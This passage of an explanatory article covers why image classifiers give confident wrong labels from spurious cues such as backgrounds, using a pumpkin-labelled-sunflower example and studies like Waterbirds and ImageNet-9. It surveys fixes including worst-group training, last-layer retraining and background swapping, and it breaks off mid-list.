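# Misleading cues in image classification: why a pumpkin can be labelled a sunflower, and why the wrong label can come with high confidence

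## What an image classifier does, and the pumpkin called a sunflower

An image classifier is a computer program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, together with a score for every label on the list. Such programs sort holiday photographs, flag skin lesions for doctors and count animals in wildlife footage. Nearly all of them today are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the right label scores highest on most of a large set of pictures that people have already labelled. Nobody gives the network a description of a cat, so its calculation can use any property of those pictures that helps produce the right label, whether or not that property belongs to the cat.

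A classifier can mislabel an object because of its surroundings, or because it shares a colour or texture with something else, and the wrong label can have a very high score. Researchers use the term "spurious cue" for something that tends to appear with a label in the training pictures but isn't part of what makes the label correct, such as green pasture in pictures of cows.

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a pumpkin in a field "sunflower" with 91 per cent confidence. Several ordinary explanations could explain this error, even though it looks absurd to a person. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how the classifier gets from the picture to the label.

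### From pixels to a label

An image classifier receives a colour photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel, giving the amounts of red, green and blue. ImageNet is the best-known collection of labelled photographs, and the sample picture in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet* measures 384 by 512 pixels, or 589,824 numbers in all. Most classifiers first shrink or crop the picture to a standard size.

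The numbers then pass through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the products in many different combinations, and applies a simple step such as replacing every negative result with zero. The results are features, meaning any properties of the image that the model computes and uses. *How AI Can Analyze Images* (Dutt and Choi, 2025), an introduction built around mushroom detection, gives the usual order as pixels, then edges, then shapes and patterns. It contrasts machine learning with older image processing, which follows fixed rules. In a trained network, a late feature need not match anything with a name. One number might rise for round orange things, and another for rows of leaves under an open sky.

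Most image classifiers use one of two designs. A convolutional network slides small filters across the picture to detect the same local patterns at every position, then combines the results over wider and wider areas. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and mixes information among all the patches at every layer, however far apart they are. Both designs usually end with one list of numerical features for the whole picture, with nothing to mark which features came from the pumpkin and which from the field.

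The last layer turns the features into one raw score per label, the logit. For label k, with features f₁ to fₘ, the logit is a weighted sum plus a constant:

zₖ = bₖ + wₖ₁f₁ + wₖ₂f₂ + … + wₖₘfₘ

A feature with a positive weight for "sunflower" pushes that label up, and one with a negative weight pushes it down. Logits can be any size and either sign, so a further formula, the softmax, turns them into positive numbers that sum to one. With n labels on the list:

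pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

The program returns the label with the highest logit, which also has the highest softmax value. People in the field usually call that value the model's confidence. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the softmax values unchanged, so the figure of 91 per cent measures only how high the logit for "sunflower" is relative to those for the other labels on the list.

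### When the right word is not on the list

Since the softmax values always sum to one, some label gets the highest value whatever the picture shows. A plain classifier has no "none of these" option unless its builders include such a label or add a rule that discards low scores. The table shows this with invented logits, for a short list of labels that lacks "pumpkin" and for the same list with "pumpkin" added.

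| Label | Logit | Softmax without "pumpkin" | Softmax with "pumpkin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| pumpkin | 10.0 | not on the list | 71.2% |
| sunflower | 9.0 | 91.0% | 26.2% |
| acorn squash | 6.0 | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| orange | 5.5 | 2.7% | 0.8% |
| hay | 5.0 | 1.7% | 0.5% |

Nothing about the photograph differs between the two columns, and neither does the logit for "sunflower". (In practice a new label would mean new training, which would shift the other logits too. The table only shows the arithmetic.)

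Real class lists have gaps like this. The standard ImageNet dataset has 1,000 classes and 1,281,167 training images, but no class for "pumpkin" or "sunflower". The classes closest to a pumpkin are "jack-o'-lantern", three squashes (spaghetti, acorn and butternut) and "orange". Those closest to a sunflower are "daisy", "rapeseed" and an orchid, the yellow lady's slipper. A classifier limited to these classes therefore cannot label a pumpkin "sunflower", though it could make a similar mistake, such as labelling it "daisy".

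An earlier edition of the list did include pumpkins. The University of Tokyo's *ILSVRC2010 annotation results #128001-#129000*, which shows a system's output on the 2010 competition images, has "pumpkin" as class 67. For a photograph of a persimmon, the system's five top labels were french fries, kumquat, acorn squash, pumpkin and banana, even though "persimmon" was also one of the classes. The organisers later dropped some of the 2010 classes, and a note on the ImageNet site gives those under the plant branch as an example.

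This mistake could happen with CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes. Krizhevsky's class list for it includes "sunflowers" among the flowers. Packt, a publisher of programming books, reprints the fruit and vegetable classes as apples, mushrooms, oranges, pears and sweet peppers. A classifier trained on this collection can therefore label a pumpkin a sunflower but has no label for pumpkins. The pictures also measure only 32 by 32 pixels, and at that size a pumpkin in a field is little more than an orange blob on green.

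### Five explanations of one error

The field may have caused the wrong label. If most sunflowers in the training pictures stood in open farmland, features of farmland can carry positive weight for "sunflower", and a field then adds to that logit even when no flower is present. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, looked through tens of thousands of photographs that ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, had misclassified. They describe classifiers that associate snow with shovels, wood with nails and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) reports that pictures of bees on a bird feeder were classified as "hummingbird", even though the correct label was available.

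Colour may also mislead a classifier, since a ripe pumpkin and a sunflower's petals are both somewhere between yellow and orange. Gizmodo's account of the work by Hendrycks's group mentions a dragonfly that a network labelled "banana", which the researchers guessed was because of a yellow shovel nearby. Only one experiment here involves actual sunflowers. *Explainability Requires Interactivity* (2021) examines a network that told sunflowers from black-eyed Susans, a smaller yellow flower with a dark centre. The exact shade of the petals hardly mattered, while a darker and slightly smaller centre could change the label to "black-eyed Susan". Both flowers are yellow, so yellow could not help to separate them, but it could matter a great deal on a list where most labels are for things that aren't yellow.

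The pumpkin's ribs may also contribute to the sunflower label. Seen from above, they run outwards from a dark stem, a little as petals do from the centre of a flower. This is plausible because Hendrycks and colleagues found that thin radiating lines could be enough for the label "harvestman", a long-legged relative of the spider. *Err on the Side of Texture* (2024) hypothesises more generally that natural photographs given confident wrong labels probably contain a texture strongly associated with another class.

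The classifier may also have responded to a real flower. Pumpkin vines have large yellow blossoms, some of which may still be open when the first fruit has coloured, and a pumpkin farm may have sunflowers along the edge of the same field. The label would then be wrong for the pumpkin in the middle of the picture, but roughly right for a pumpkin blossom or entirely right for a sunflower elsewhere in it. Photographs often contain more than one nameable object. Hendrycks and colleagues had graduate students memorise the class list to keep such pictures out of their test sets.

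The labels may also be at fault. The list may lack "pumpkin", as in the table above, or the people who labelled the training pictures may have labelled some pumpkins "sunflower", in which case the network learned the error from them. There is good evidence that a classifier can be highly confident when the right label is missing from its list. Hendrycks and colleagues collected 2,000 photographs of things that are not on the ImageNet list but that ResNet-50 had given an ImageNet label with high confidence. Because they selected the photographs for these errors, the collection shows that such errors occur but not how often.

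One photograph and one wrong label are not enough to tell which of these explanations is right, because each predicts the same output. More than one could be right. The logit is a sum, so the field might add two points to "sunflower", the colour one and a half and the ribs a half, with none of them large enough to cause the error alone. The error may therefore have no single cause. Distinguishing the explanations requires changing one thing, such as moving the same pumpkin to a kitchen table, and running the classifier again.

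### Sheep in empty meadows, and a tank nobody can find

In the best-known real case similar to the pumpkin, an image-labelling service tagged sheep in meadows that had none. Janelle Shane, a research scientist in optics, had given Microsoft Azure's commercial service photographs of green, treeless hillsides. She zoomed in on one picture and checked every speck of it for sheep. The tag appeared every time for landscapes of this type, she reports. Shane described the results on her blog, AI Weirdness, and Nautilus also published the post as *This Neural Net Hallucinates Sheep* (2018).

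Shane also looked at the reverse case, real sheep in unusual places. The network labelled sheep indoors as cats, sheep on leashes or in someone's arms as dogs, and goats in trees as birds or possibly giraffes. It labelled sheep painted orange as flowers, which is about the closest published example to the pumpkin called a sunflower. Shane concluded that the network had learned to attach the word "sheep" to grassy, treeless landscapes.

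Shane's conclusion is plausible, and her two kinds of evidence support each other, since the "sheep" tag appeared on pictures of the usual scenery without sheep and was missing from pictures of sheep elsewhere. But the evidence is informal. She doesn't say how many pictures she tried, and the photographs of sheep in the kitchen and on the hill also differed in lighting, distance and many other ways. She used another program, NeuralTalk2, for most of a Twitter thread of similar mistakes, so the examples don't all come from one system. Azure's service also returned a caption and several tags per picture, so "sheep" did not have to score higher than every other word, as "sunflower" does in the pumpkin example.

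Anyone can inspect Shane's pictures, but not the evidence for a much older story that teachers and journalists have told for decades. In the usual telling, the US Army trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. It worked perfectly until somebody noticed that all the tank pictures were taken on cloudy days and all the others on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather instead of the tanks. The writer known as Gwern searched for the source and described the results in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. The versions disagree about the decade, the army, whether the tanks were photographed in sun or cloud, and whether the giveaway was the weather, the time of day or the way a laboratory had developed the film. None of them leads back to a first-hand report.

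Gwern did find that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled, in 2013, raising the question of brightness at a talk about half a century earlier. The talk was on a network that detected tanks, and Fredkin suggested that it might only be telling bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody seems to have shown that he was right. The talk was most likely about work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who published in 1964 on recognising tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal later wrote that the method had worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. A 1962 report from the same project describes a processing step that removes absolute brightness from the pictures, which would have eliminated the cue in the legend. Because the final reports were classified, a search like this cannot rule out a failure, but it is up to the people who tell the story to prove it.

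A similar story, about a network that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, comes from a real experiment, but retellings changed what happened. The researchers had trained the bad classifier on purpose, to see whether people would notice. Gwern advises people to stop repeating the tank story and use documented cases, because a legend gives no idea of how common or serious the problem is.

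One documented case comes from Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher whose project photographed insects of 54 classes in alcohol. Student workers photographed one box of specimens, and so one class, at a time, and different bubbles formed in the alcohol on different days. The classifier was surprisingly accurate, but a saliency map, which marks the parts of a picture that most affect the label, showed that it was using the bubbles instead of the insects. The accuracy score did not reveal this because the test pictures had the same bubbles.

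## How training turns a field into evidence for a flower

The classifier learned to use the bubbles in Dietterich's insect photographs because they helped predict the label. Training gives more weight to features that make the right label more probable on the training pictures.

### What the training rule rewards

Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. Most classifiers use the cross-entropy, which for one picture is minus the natural logarithm of the correct label's softmax value. The loss is about 0.1 when that value is 0.9, and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. The computer works out how each weight affects the loss, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this over the whole collection many times.

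In the last layer the step has a simple form. Let wₖⱼ be the weight of feature j for label k, and pₖ the softmax value of that label. Let yₖ be 1 if k is the correct label and 0 otherwise. After one picture the weight changes by

Δwₖⱼ = η (yₖ − pₖ) fⱼ

where η is a small number that sets the size of the steps. Suppose feature j is 1 for pictures with a field and 0 for the rest. A sunflower in a field, with a softmax value of 0.6 for "sunflower" so far, raises the field's weight for "sunflower" by 0.4η. A pumpkin in a field lowers it. If the collection has twenty sunflowers in fields for every pumpkin in a field, the increases outweigh the decreases at first and the weight climbs. The formula depends on the size of the feature and the size of the error, and on nothing else. Where in the picture the feature came from doesn't enter into it.

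The weight stops changing when its increases and decreases cancel over the whole collection. For a feature that is either on or off, this happens when the average softmax value of "sunflower" over all the field pictures equals the share of those pictures that show sunflowers. If 95 per cent of them do, training pushes the average towards 95 per cent. An extended version of the same rule adjusts the earlier layers, strengthening any feature that would lower the loss, so a field detector can form without anyone intending it.

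Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) make the same point more generally in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. A network that learns only to tell labels apart will use any feature that is sufficient to separate its training pictures, and it does not learn what a typical example looks like. When that feature is a spurious cue, the network has learned a shortcut, a decision rule that works on familiar pictures but fails when the cue appears without the object or the object appears without the cue.

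### The odds of sunflower against pumpkin

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a field ought to shift the answer. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability of one label divided by the probability of the other:

odds of sunflower against pumpkin = prior odds × object evidence × background evidence

The prior odds are the number of sunflower pictures divided by the number of pumpkin pictures, before anyone looks at a particular photograph. The object evidence is the probability of the object's visible features (its colour, its ribs, its outline) in a sunflower picture, divided by their probability in a pumpkin picture. The background evidence is the same ratio for the field:

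background evidence = P(field | sunflower) / P(field | pumpkin)

Multiplying the two kinds of evidence assumes that they are independent given the label. This means that in sunflower pictures, the flower must look the same on average whether or not it is in a field, and the same goes for pumpkins. Real photographs only roughly satisfy this assumption, because a sunflower in a field is often far away and one of hundreds, while a sunflower in a vase fills the frame.

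Suppose a collection has equally many pictures of sunflowers and pumpkins, so the prior odds are 1:1. The object in the photograph looks more like a pumpkin, which favours that label by 4:1. Fields appear in 40 per cent of the sunflower pictures and 2 per cent of the pumpkin pictures, so the field favours sunflower by 20:1. Multiplying these gives 1 × 1/4 × 20 = 5, or odds of 5:1 for sunflower, a probability of 83 per cent. The table compares this case with two variations.

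| Situation | Object evidence (sunflower : pumpkin) | Background evidence | Resulting odds | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fields in 40% of sunflower and 2% of pumpkin pictures | 1:4 | 20:1 | 5:1 | sunflower, 83% |
| Same field, counted as two independent cues | 1:4 | 20:1 twice, or 400:1 | 100:1 | sunflower, 99% |
| Fields equally common for both | 1:4 | 1:1 | 1:4 | pumpkin, 80% |

The 91 per cent in the opening pumpkin example corresponds to odds of about 10:1 in favour of sunflower. The same pumpkin would reach those odds if the field favoured sunflower by 40:1.

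Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, here 0 − 1.4 + 3.0 = 1.6. The classifier's last layer also computes a sum, of weighted features, and with two labels the softmax turns a gap of 1.6 between the logits into odds of 5:1. So a classifier can behave very much like the formula without containing anything that looks like Bayes' rule.

The second row of the table shows a case where the independence assumption fails badly. Suppose one feature responds to green ground and another to rows of leaves under an open sky. The two nearly always occur together, so the second adds almost no information, and the correct odds are still about 5:1. Multiplying by 20 again wrongly gives 100:1. A last layer has some protection against this mistake because training adjusts all its weights together. Once the weight for green ground accounts for the sunflowers, little error remains to push up the weight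 for rows of leaves. This protection only covers combinations that were common in the training pictures.

If the frequencies are as stated, the 5:1 in the first row is correct, because five out of six pictures with this sort of object in a field show sunflowers. A classifier that ignored the field would make more mistakes on such a collection. The problem arises with a distribution shift, a difference between the pictures in training and the pictures in use. For example, a visitor to a pumpkin farm in October photographs nearly every pumpkin in a field. The true background evidence there is close to 1:1, as in the last row, but the classifier's weights still contain the 20:1 learned in training.

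### Sunflowers and pumpkins in a real collection

*NICO++* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2022) is a public collection of about 232,000 photographs in 80 categories, including pumpkin and sunflower. Each photograph also has a label for its context. Ten contexts apply to every category, among them grass, water, autumn, winter and indoor.

Those ten contexts include 1,742 sunflower photographs, of which 327 (18.8 per cent) are on grass, and 1,638 pumpkin photographs, of which 236 (14.4 per cent) are on grass. Grass therefore favours sunflower by only 1.3:1. If that ratio replaces the 20:1 in the invented example, the formula still favours the correct label, pumpkin, with a probability of about 75 per cent. An autumn setting has a much stronger effect in the opposite direction. It appears in 54 of the sunflower photographs and 289 of the pumpkin photographs, which favours pumpkin by 5.7:1. If the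 same pumpkin is among fallen leaves instead, the probability of the correct label rises to 96 per cent.

Whether a background cue helps or harms depends on the collection of images. The label "grass" is broad and includes lawns, whereas the field in the pumpkin example is farmland. A narrower label might give a larger ratio.

These counts don't measure how often sunflowers and pumpkins appear in each setting in real life. Zhang and colleagues searched the web for a category together with a context, using phrases such as "dog sitting on grass", and aimed for at least 200 photographs in most of the ten shared contexts. Many of the smaller entries in their table are exactly 50, which looks like a minimum, and the 54 autumn sunflowers are just above it. Winter contains 165 sunflowers and 64 pumpkins, which can hardly reflect what people see in gardens. The collection also has separate contexts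 for each category, and the largest for sunflowers is "with sunglass", with 144 photographs. The counts do show that one category can appear several times as often as another in the same context, even after researchers have tried to spread both across contexts.

Zhang and colleagues trained networks on six of the same collection's ten contexts and tested them on the other four. An ordinary network correctly labelled about 80 per cent of the pictures in the "rock" context, 77 per cent outdoors and 75 per cent in dim light, but only 58 per cent indoors. Part of the drop may be because indoor pictures are harder to classify. But none of the six training contexts was indoors, and learned frequencies help least when a background is missing from training.

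*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, describes two sources of unequal frequencies. Some exist in the world, because waterbirds spend more time on water than landbirds do. Others come from how people gathered the pictures, as when one photographer's signature appears on all the waterbirds and none of the landbirds. Sunflowers and pumpkins probably involve both sources. Both plants grow in open fields, so the difference in their backgrounds may come largely from people photographing pumpkins after the harvest, on doorsteps and kitchen tables. A larger collection gathered in the same way would reproduce that difference. Geirhos and colleagues similarly observe that adding data rarely removes opportunities for shortcuts.

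The survey also points out that which cue is spurious depends on the task. A program meant to recognise habitats should rely on the water rather than the bird.

### Why easy cues come first

The odds formula treats all evidence alike, but networks learn some features more easily than others. The flower alone is enough to label a photograph of a sunflower in a field, so a network could in principle learn the flower and ignore the field.

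Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its performance fell to random guessing when the researchers put the shapes in other positions. It had learned to use position, although shape would have worked just as well on every training picture.

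The usual test of a classifier cannot reveal this kind of shortcut. Researchers normally split one collection at random into training and test sets, so both have the same arrangement of stars and moons. Geirhos and colleagues distinguish rules that fit only the training pictures from rules that also work on new pictures from the same source. Shortcuts are in the second group, so only pictures that differ systematically from the collection can distinguish them from the rule the builders intended.

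The training rule itself partly explains why networks favour easy cues. The factor (yₖ − pₖ) shrinks as the predictions improve. If a detector for fields forms early and raises the probability of "sunflower" to 0.95 on most sunflower pictures, the remaining error is 0.05, and each such picture moves the weights only an eighth as far as it did when the probability was 0.6. Several layers may have to work together before the network can use the spiral of seeds in the flower's centre, and by then little error is left to change the weights. Geirhos and colleagues say that cross-entropy makes networks more likely to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor, and that the usual methods of adjusting the weights also favour simple functions.

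Which cues are easy to use depends on the network's design. The star-and-moon network connected every pixel to every unit in the next layer, which makes position easy to use. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which looks for the same pattern everywhere in the image, would not have this shortcut. But green ground and sky are easy for nearly any design to use, because they cover much of the frame and show up in simple measurements of colour.

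Animals do something similar. Geirhos and colleagues repeat a story they were told about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour. This was surprising because rats have poor colour vision, and it turned out that they were smelling the paint. In a better-documented effect called blocking, an animal that has already linked a flash of light to food sometimes fails to link a new, equally reliable signal to the food.

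*Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) describes a harder version of the star-and-moon test. The top half of each picture showed a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom half showed something harder to recognise, such as a car or a truck, and determined the label. When the two halves always agreed in training, the network scored 0 per cent on at least one kind of test picture in which they disagreed. When they disagreed in 1 or 5 per cent of the training pictures, the network learned the bottom half much better. A few exceptions can make a large difference because they are the only training pictures on which relying on the easy cue produces a large error.

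Ease is only part of the explanation. The 2024 survey reports that networks also learn shortcuts when the proper cue is noisier than the spurious one. That could easily apply to a pumpkin half hidden under leaves in a photograph that is otherwise all field. Very large networks can also memorise the few exceptions. A network could get its 2 per cent of pumpkins in fields right by storing those pictures, without learning anything that would help it classify a new picture of a pumpkin.

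### Birds on the wrong background

If the training frequencies cause the error, then changing them should remove it. The standard dataset for testing this is Waterbirds, which Shiori Sagawa and colleagues built in 2019 by combining birds from one photograph collection with land or water scenes from another. The classifier labels each image "landbird" or "waterbird". Because the researchers chose the backgrounds, they could set exactly how often each kind of bird appeared in each kind of scene.

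The training set contains 3,498 landbirds on land (73 per cent), 184 landbirds on water (4 per cent), 56 waterbirds on land (1 per cent) and 1,057 waterbirds on water (22 per cent). The percentages are from *Language-assisted Vision Model Debugger* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023).

A land background occurs with 95 per cent of the landbirds and 5 per cent of the waterbirds, so it is evidence of 19:1 for "landbird". Landbirds are also 3.3 times as common. Multiplying the two, as in the odds formula, gives 62:1 for "landbird" before the bird's own features are considered. A waterbird on land gets the right label only if its features favour "waterbird" by more than that. For a landbird on water, the background favours "waterbird" but the prior favours "landbird", so the odds against the right label are lower, at 5.7:1.

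Researchers judge classifiers on Waterbirds by worst-group accuracy, the share of correct labels in whichever of the four groups does worst. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way, starting from weights pretrained on ImageNet. Its average accuracy was 98.1 per cent, with each group weighted by its share of the training set, but its worst-group accuracy was 74.9 per cent.

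They then varied the frequencies. They made new versions of the collection in which the background matched the bird in 50, 95 or 100 per cent of the training pictures, and trained a separate network on each. Worst-group accuracy was 91.9 per cent for the first, 73.8 for the second and 38.4 for the third. To get from 95 to 50 per cent they swapped the backgrounds of as few pictures as possible and left the birds alone, so the backgrounds are the obvious cause of the improvement. (The 100 per cent version also lost the 240 exceptions altogether, so it is slightly smaller.)

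They also reversed the task, so that the network had to name the background and the bird was the misleading cue. The results were nearly the same, at 93.2, 77.4 and 36.1 per cent, so the bird misled the network about as much as the background had. This counts against the idea that backgrounds are especially likely to mislead networks. In these images at least, the networks used whatever went with the label, whether it was the bird or the background.

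### Training on the worst-off group

Collecting a balanced set of photographs is often impractical, so researchers have looked for ways to get the same benefit from an unbalanced one. The most direct is to make some errors count more than others. Worst-group training, or Group DRO (for distributionally robust optimisation), sorts the training pictures into groups by label and background. It tracks the loss in each group during training and gives extra weight to the groups where the loss is highest. The 56 waterbirds on land then count for far more than their 1 per cent share for as long as the network gets them wrong.

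Kirichenko and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 91.4 per cent for this method, against 74.9 per cent for ordinary training. Average accuracy drops from 98.1 to 93.5 per cent. The odds formula predicts this loss, because the averages are weighted by the training shares. In the training data a land background nearly always comes with a landbird, so ignoring the background discards useful information.

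The method takes a lot of work because someone has to record the background of every training picture. They also have to know in advance that the background is the problem. Kirichenko and colleagues add that finding good settings requires training the whole network several times.

In the pumpkin example, the groups would be pumpkins in fields, pumpkins elsewhere, sunflowers in fields and sunflowers elsewhere. The method would concentrate on the pumpkins in fields, so it could not help if the collection had none.

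### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues first train the network in the ordinary way on the unbalanced collection. They then discard the last layer, keep the earlier layers unchanged, and fit a new last layer to the features those layers produce from a small set of pictures in which all four groups are equally large. On Waterbirds this set has about 500 pictures, and each picture yields 2,048 features. Because there are so many more features than pictures, they add a penalty that drives unhelpful weights to zero. They repeat the fit ten times on different balanced selections and average the weights.

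Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9 to 92.9 per cent, slightly higher than with worst-group training, while average accuracy fell to 94.2 per cent. Once the features have been computed, the second stage takes only minutes on one graphics processor, even for 1.2 million pictures. It still needs background labels, but only for the small set.

A last layer can only form weighted sums of the features it receives. If a new last layer identifies waterbirds on land correctly, those features must already have contained the information that distinguishes the birds. The old network had features for the birds but gave them too little weight relative to the background.

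Other results from the same work support this reading. The researchers took networks trained on the usual mixture and tested them on birds against plain grey, which removed the misleading scenery. Worst-group accuracy was 93.7 per cent, close to the 95.5 per cent of a network trained on grey backgrounds from the start. Even the network trained without any exceptions scored 94 per cent on grey, compared with 38.4 per cent with scenery.

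For each test picture, they also computed the logit for the bird alone and the logit for the background alone, and the sum came close to the logit for the complete picture. The odds formula adds evidence in the same way when it is written in logarithms. This may not hold for natural photographs, because Waterbirds pictures are made by pasting a bird onto an unrelated scene.

In another check, retraining every layer from scratch on the small balanced set gave a worst-group accuracy of only 35.6 per cent. The set has far too few pictures to teach a network about birds, but enough to reweight what the network has already learned.

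The networks may have learned to recognise birds at least partly from ImageNet, which contains many birds and supplied the starting weights for all of them. When the researchers skipped training on Waterbirds and only fitted a new last layer to the ImageNet features, accuracy in the worst group was still 88.7 per cent. When they skipped ImageNet instead, the ordinary network scored 6.9 per cent, and a new last layer raised that to only 53.9. Waterbirds has fewer than 5,000 training pictures, which is probably too few to learn good bird features from scratch. CelebA is a much larger collection of celebrity faces, and blond men make up 1 per cent of its pictures. On that collection, a new last layer raised worst-group accuracy at recognising hair colour from 39.8 to 85.0 per cent in a network without ImageNet training.

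The method can also fail because the network lacks the necessary features. In the domino pictures whose two halves always agreed, a new last layer could identify the bottom half when it showed digits or clothes, even though the original network had scored 0 per cent. It was not highly accurate for cars and trucks, the hardest case. A network may never learn the proper cue if an easy cue predicts the label perfectly and the proper one is much harder to learn.

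Someone with the sunflower classifier could run the same test by training a new last layer on a few hundred photographs, split evenly among pumpkins in fields, pumpkins indoors, sunflowers in fields and sunflowers indoors. If the new layer corrected the label on new photographs of pumpkins in fields, the classifier already had adequate features for pumpkins. If it didn't, the fault would probably be in the earlier layers.

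### Swapping the backgrounds

Worst-group training and last-layer retraining both need some pictures that break the pattern. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, published in June 2026, describe a way to manufacture them. It has three steps:

1. A small auxiliary network learns to separate the object from the background. People label 287 of the Waterbirds training pictures for it, marking which squares of a coarse grid contain the bird. The network then does the same for the rest of the collection.
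2. An image-filling program removes the bird from each picture and paints in the hole, which leaves a complete background.
3. During training, the computer pastes each bird onto a background drawn at random, half the time from the landbird pictures and half the time from the waterbird pictures. It also shifts, rotates and resizes the bird.

In the odds formula, the third step sets the background evidence to about 1:1. Nobody has to label the backgrounds as land or water, because the bird labels serve as a rough substitute.

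Roder and Schweighofer tested the method on the usual Waterbirds collection and on a version without the 240 exceptions. They ran the other methods under the same conditions. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Method | With exceptions in training | Without exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Worst-group training | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.7% | 15.1% |
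| Background swapping | above 92.7% | 92.2% |

The right-hand column shows the main advantage. When the training pictures contain no exceptions, worst-group training has no poorly classified group to focus on, and last-layer retraining has no balanced data to refit on. The best earlier method in that setting, from Chun-Hao Chang and colleagues, reached 79.1 per cent but requires an exact outline of the bird in every training picture.

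Last-layer retraining fails here because its second stage lacks suitable pictures, not because the features are inadequate. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a network on pictures without exceptions. When they fitted a new last layer to a balanced set that included exceptions, worst-group accuracy rose from 31.9 to 89.9 per cent.

Worst-group training scores noticeably lower in this comparison than the 91.4 per cent that Kirichenko and colleagues list. A likely reason is that Roder and Schweighofer used ordinary accuracy to decide when to stop training, to avoid using information about the backgrounds, whereas earlier work generally used background labels to choose the settings. If so, some of the reported success of worst-group training depends on background labels for the validation pictures as well as the training pictures.

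The quality of the filled-in background matters little. Using the picture's average colour instead of an image-filling program lowers accuracy by only a few points. Accuracy also hardly suffers if the labelled squares include some background along with the bird, but it drops sharply if they leave out parts of the bird. Presumably those parts then end up in backgrounds behind the other kind of bird, so some training pictures contain pieces of both.

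The method needs labelled squares and a full round of training on the edited pictures, and it can put objects in absurd places. Its results also vary between collections. On a collection of vehicles built by Roder and Schweighofer, background swapping raised accuracy in the worst group from 9.5 per cent with ordinary training to 87.2. On the hardest version of Spawrious, a collection of computer-generated dogs in six kinds of scenery, it raised accuracy only from 51.3 to 64.3 per cent. A pasted pumpkin also keeps its colour and ribs, so if those raise the logit for "sunflower", a new background will not remove their contribution.

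## How much the background changes the label in experiments

Researchers built Waterbirds so that the background matched the label 95 per cent of the time. Backgrounds in ordinary photographs match the label less consistently, so they may mislead a classifier less often. Several groups have measured this effect by cutting objects out of real photographs, putting them on other backgrounds and counting the classifier's errors.

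### ImageNet-9

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, which they called ImageNet-9: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. They then made several altered versions of the images. Some keep only the background, with the object blacked out or covered by a strip of nearby scenery. Another keeps only the object, on a black background. Three more put the object on the background of a different photograph, chosen from the same class, a random class, or the next class on the list.

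Networks trained only on backgrounds correctly labelled about 40 to 50 per cent of test pictures, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. The backgrounds therefore contain useful information, but a classifier might ignore it when the object is also visible. To check this, Xiao and colleagues trained networks on whole photographs and tested them on backgrounds alone. These networks scored between 41 and 46 per cent, so they had learned to use the backgrounds even though every training picture contained the object.

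A little of that score comes from the editing, because the size of the covered rectangle shows roughly how large the object was. A network trained only on objects against black still scored about 23 per cent on the background pictures.

Swapping the backgrounds of photographs shows how much they matter when the object is visible. A ResNet-50 trained on whole photographs of the nine classes labelled 96.3 per cent of unaltered test photographs correctly. Its accuracy was 89.9 per cent when the background came from another picture of the same class, and 75.6 per cent when it came from a random class. The first drop is probably due more to cutting and pasting than to misleading scenery, since a fish is still in the sort of place where fish are photographed. The further drop of 14.3 points between same-class and random-class backgrounds is a better estimate of the background's effect.

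That second drop was between 13 and 22 points for the networks trained on the nine classes. For networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, it was between 6 and 14 points (6.0 for ResNet-50). Xiao and colleagues could not explain the difference. Training on finer classes reduced the drop by just 2.3 points, and training on more pictures had no noticeable effect.

The researchers also looked for the worst background for each object. For 87.5 per cent of the objects, at least one background made the classifier return the background's class instead of the object's. They tried many backgrounds for each object and needed only one to succeed, so this figure doesn't show how harmful a typical background is. But some backgrounds affected a wide range of objects. One from an insect photograph made the classifier label 52 per cent of the other objects "insect".

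Backgrounds also helped the classifier. It labelled about 35 per cent of the test photographs correctly when they were whole but incorrectly when the object was on a random background. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the classifier needed the original background for these pictures. The figure is probably somewhat too high, because bad cutting may have made some objects unrecognisable.

As with the background swapping in Waterbirds, training on random backgrounds made the networks rely less on the background. Accuracy on objects with random backgrounds rose by 17.3 points, but accuracy on ordinary photographs fell. Xiao and colleagues also found that networks that did better on ImageNet were better at labelling both backgrounds alone and objects on the wrong background. Progress on ImageNet therefore came both from using backgrounds better and from recognising objects better.

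### How ImageNet-OOC1k grades the mismatch

A pumpkin in a sunflower field is a milder mismatch than a pumpkin in a swimming pool, but ImageNet-9 treats every wrong background alike. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, built a larger collection, ImageNet-OOC1k, to find out how accuracy changes as the object and the background become less related. They made it in three steps:

1. They took existing outlines of the objects in ImageNet's validation photographs and cut out 12,321 objects from 918 classes.
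2. They removed the object from 1,137 photographs with an image-filling program. A person chose the area to remove, repeated the filling where necessary and discarded the failures.
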